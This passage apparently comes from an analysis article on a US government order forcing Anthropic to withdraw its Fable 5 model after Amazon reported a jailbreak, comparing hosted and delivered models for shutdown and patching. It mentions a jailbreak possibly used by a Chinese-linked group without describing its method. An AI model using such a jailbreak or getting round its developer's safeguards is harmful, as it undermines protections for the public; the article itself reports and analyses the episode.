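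Amazon had interests on both sides. It owned shares in Anthropic and sold Claude, so a shutdown could cost it money, but it had also agreed to invest in OpenAI. As a host, Amazon could at most have stopped offering the models on its own cloud. Its warning had a much wider effect because the government could order Anthropic to act everywhere.

Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, while Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, the warning looks more like ordinary security work than an attempt to harm a competitor of OpenAI.

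The government and Anthropic also disagree about what happened next. The White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said officials had not identified specific concerns. Amodei reportedly argued on calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow.

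These accounts are partly compatible. Officials could have spent hours on the phone and then set a 90-minute deadline, and Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model because he thought the problem was minor. The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous the jailbreak was, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what it revealed. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but couldn't say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

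Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. People had good reason to ask about one, because the administration had called Anthropic a national security risk three months earlier. But a warning from one of Anthropic's investors gave officials a separate reason to act.

Over the weekend, senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington to meet officials. Sacks said the administration wanted the company to fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. The public regained access to Fable models, and by November people could use a later version, Fable 5.2. But an official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

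### Why a hosted model is easier to stop

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 for every user with an order to one company, Anthropic, without first winning a lawsuit. Anthropic controlled the service and had strong reasons to obey, since breaking export controls can lead to heavy fines and criminal charges.

If Anthropic had instead delivered copies of Fable 5 to a thousand customers, the same order would have stopped new deliveries but left the existing copies running. Officials would have had to find each customer and persuade or force it to switch the model off, and some customers would have been in countries where American orders are hard to enforce. A few cloud providers might have run many of the copies, which would have made the task easier. Anthropic could have done little more than ask its customers to cooperate.

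The government can also have trouble getting a developer to change a delivered model, as its threat to use the Defense Production Act shows. An order could have removed the two bans from Anthropic's contract, and the Pentagon could then have used its existing copies for anything they were able to do. But removing a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model would have required retraining it. Anthropic's engineers were the obvious people to do that, and a court can't easily make unwilling engineers do good work.

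A delivered copy protects customers against a sudden shutdown. After the June order, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. A hospital with its own copy could have kept using it, but only if the United States had allowed Anthropic to export that copy.

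But the hospital's copy would also have stayed vulnerable to the jailbreak. Anthropic can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, whereas anyone running their own copy has to test and install the replacement. That might take a hospital weeks, and a criminal who had stolen a copy would keep the old version.

Developers face a similar choice when they want to limit what a customer does. They can rely on a contract, but may never find out if the customer breaks it. They can train the model to refuse, but after the September ruling the Pentagon may treat that as grounds for excluding them. They can also insist on hosting the model themselves, but a military with classified networks is unlikely to accept that when Google, for example, has already agreed to let it use Gemini there.
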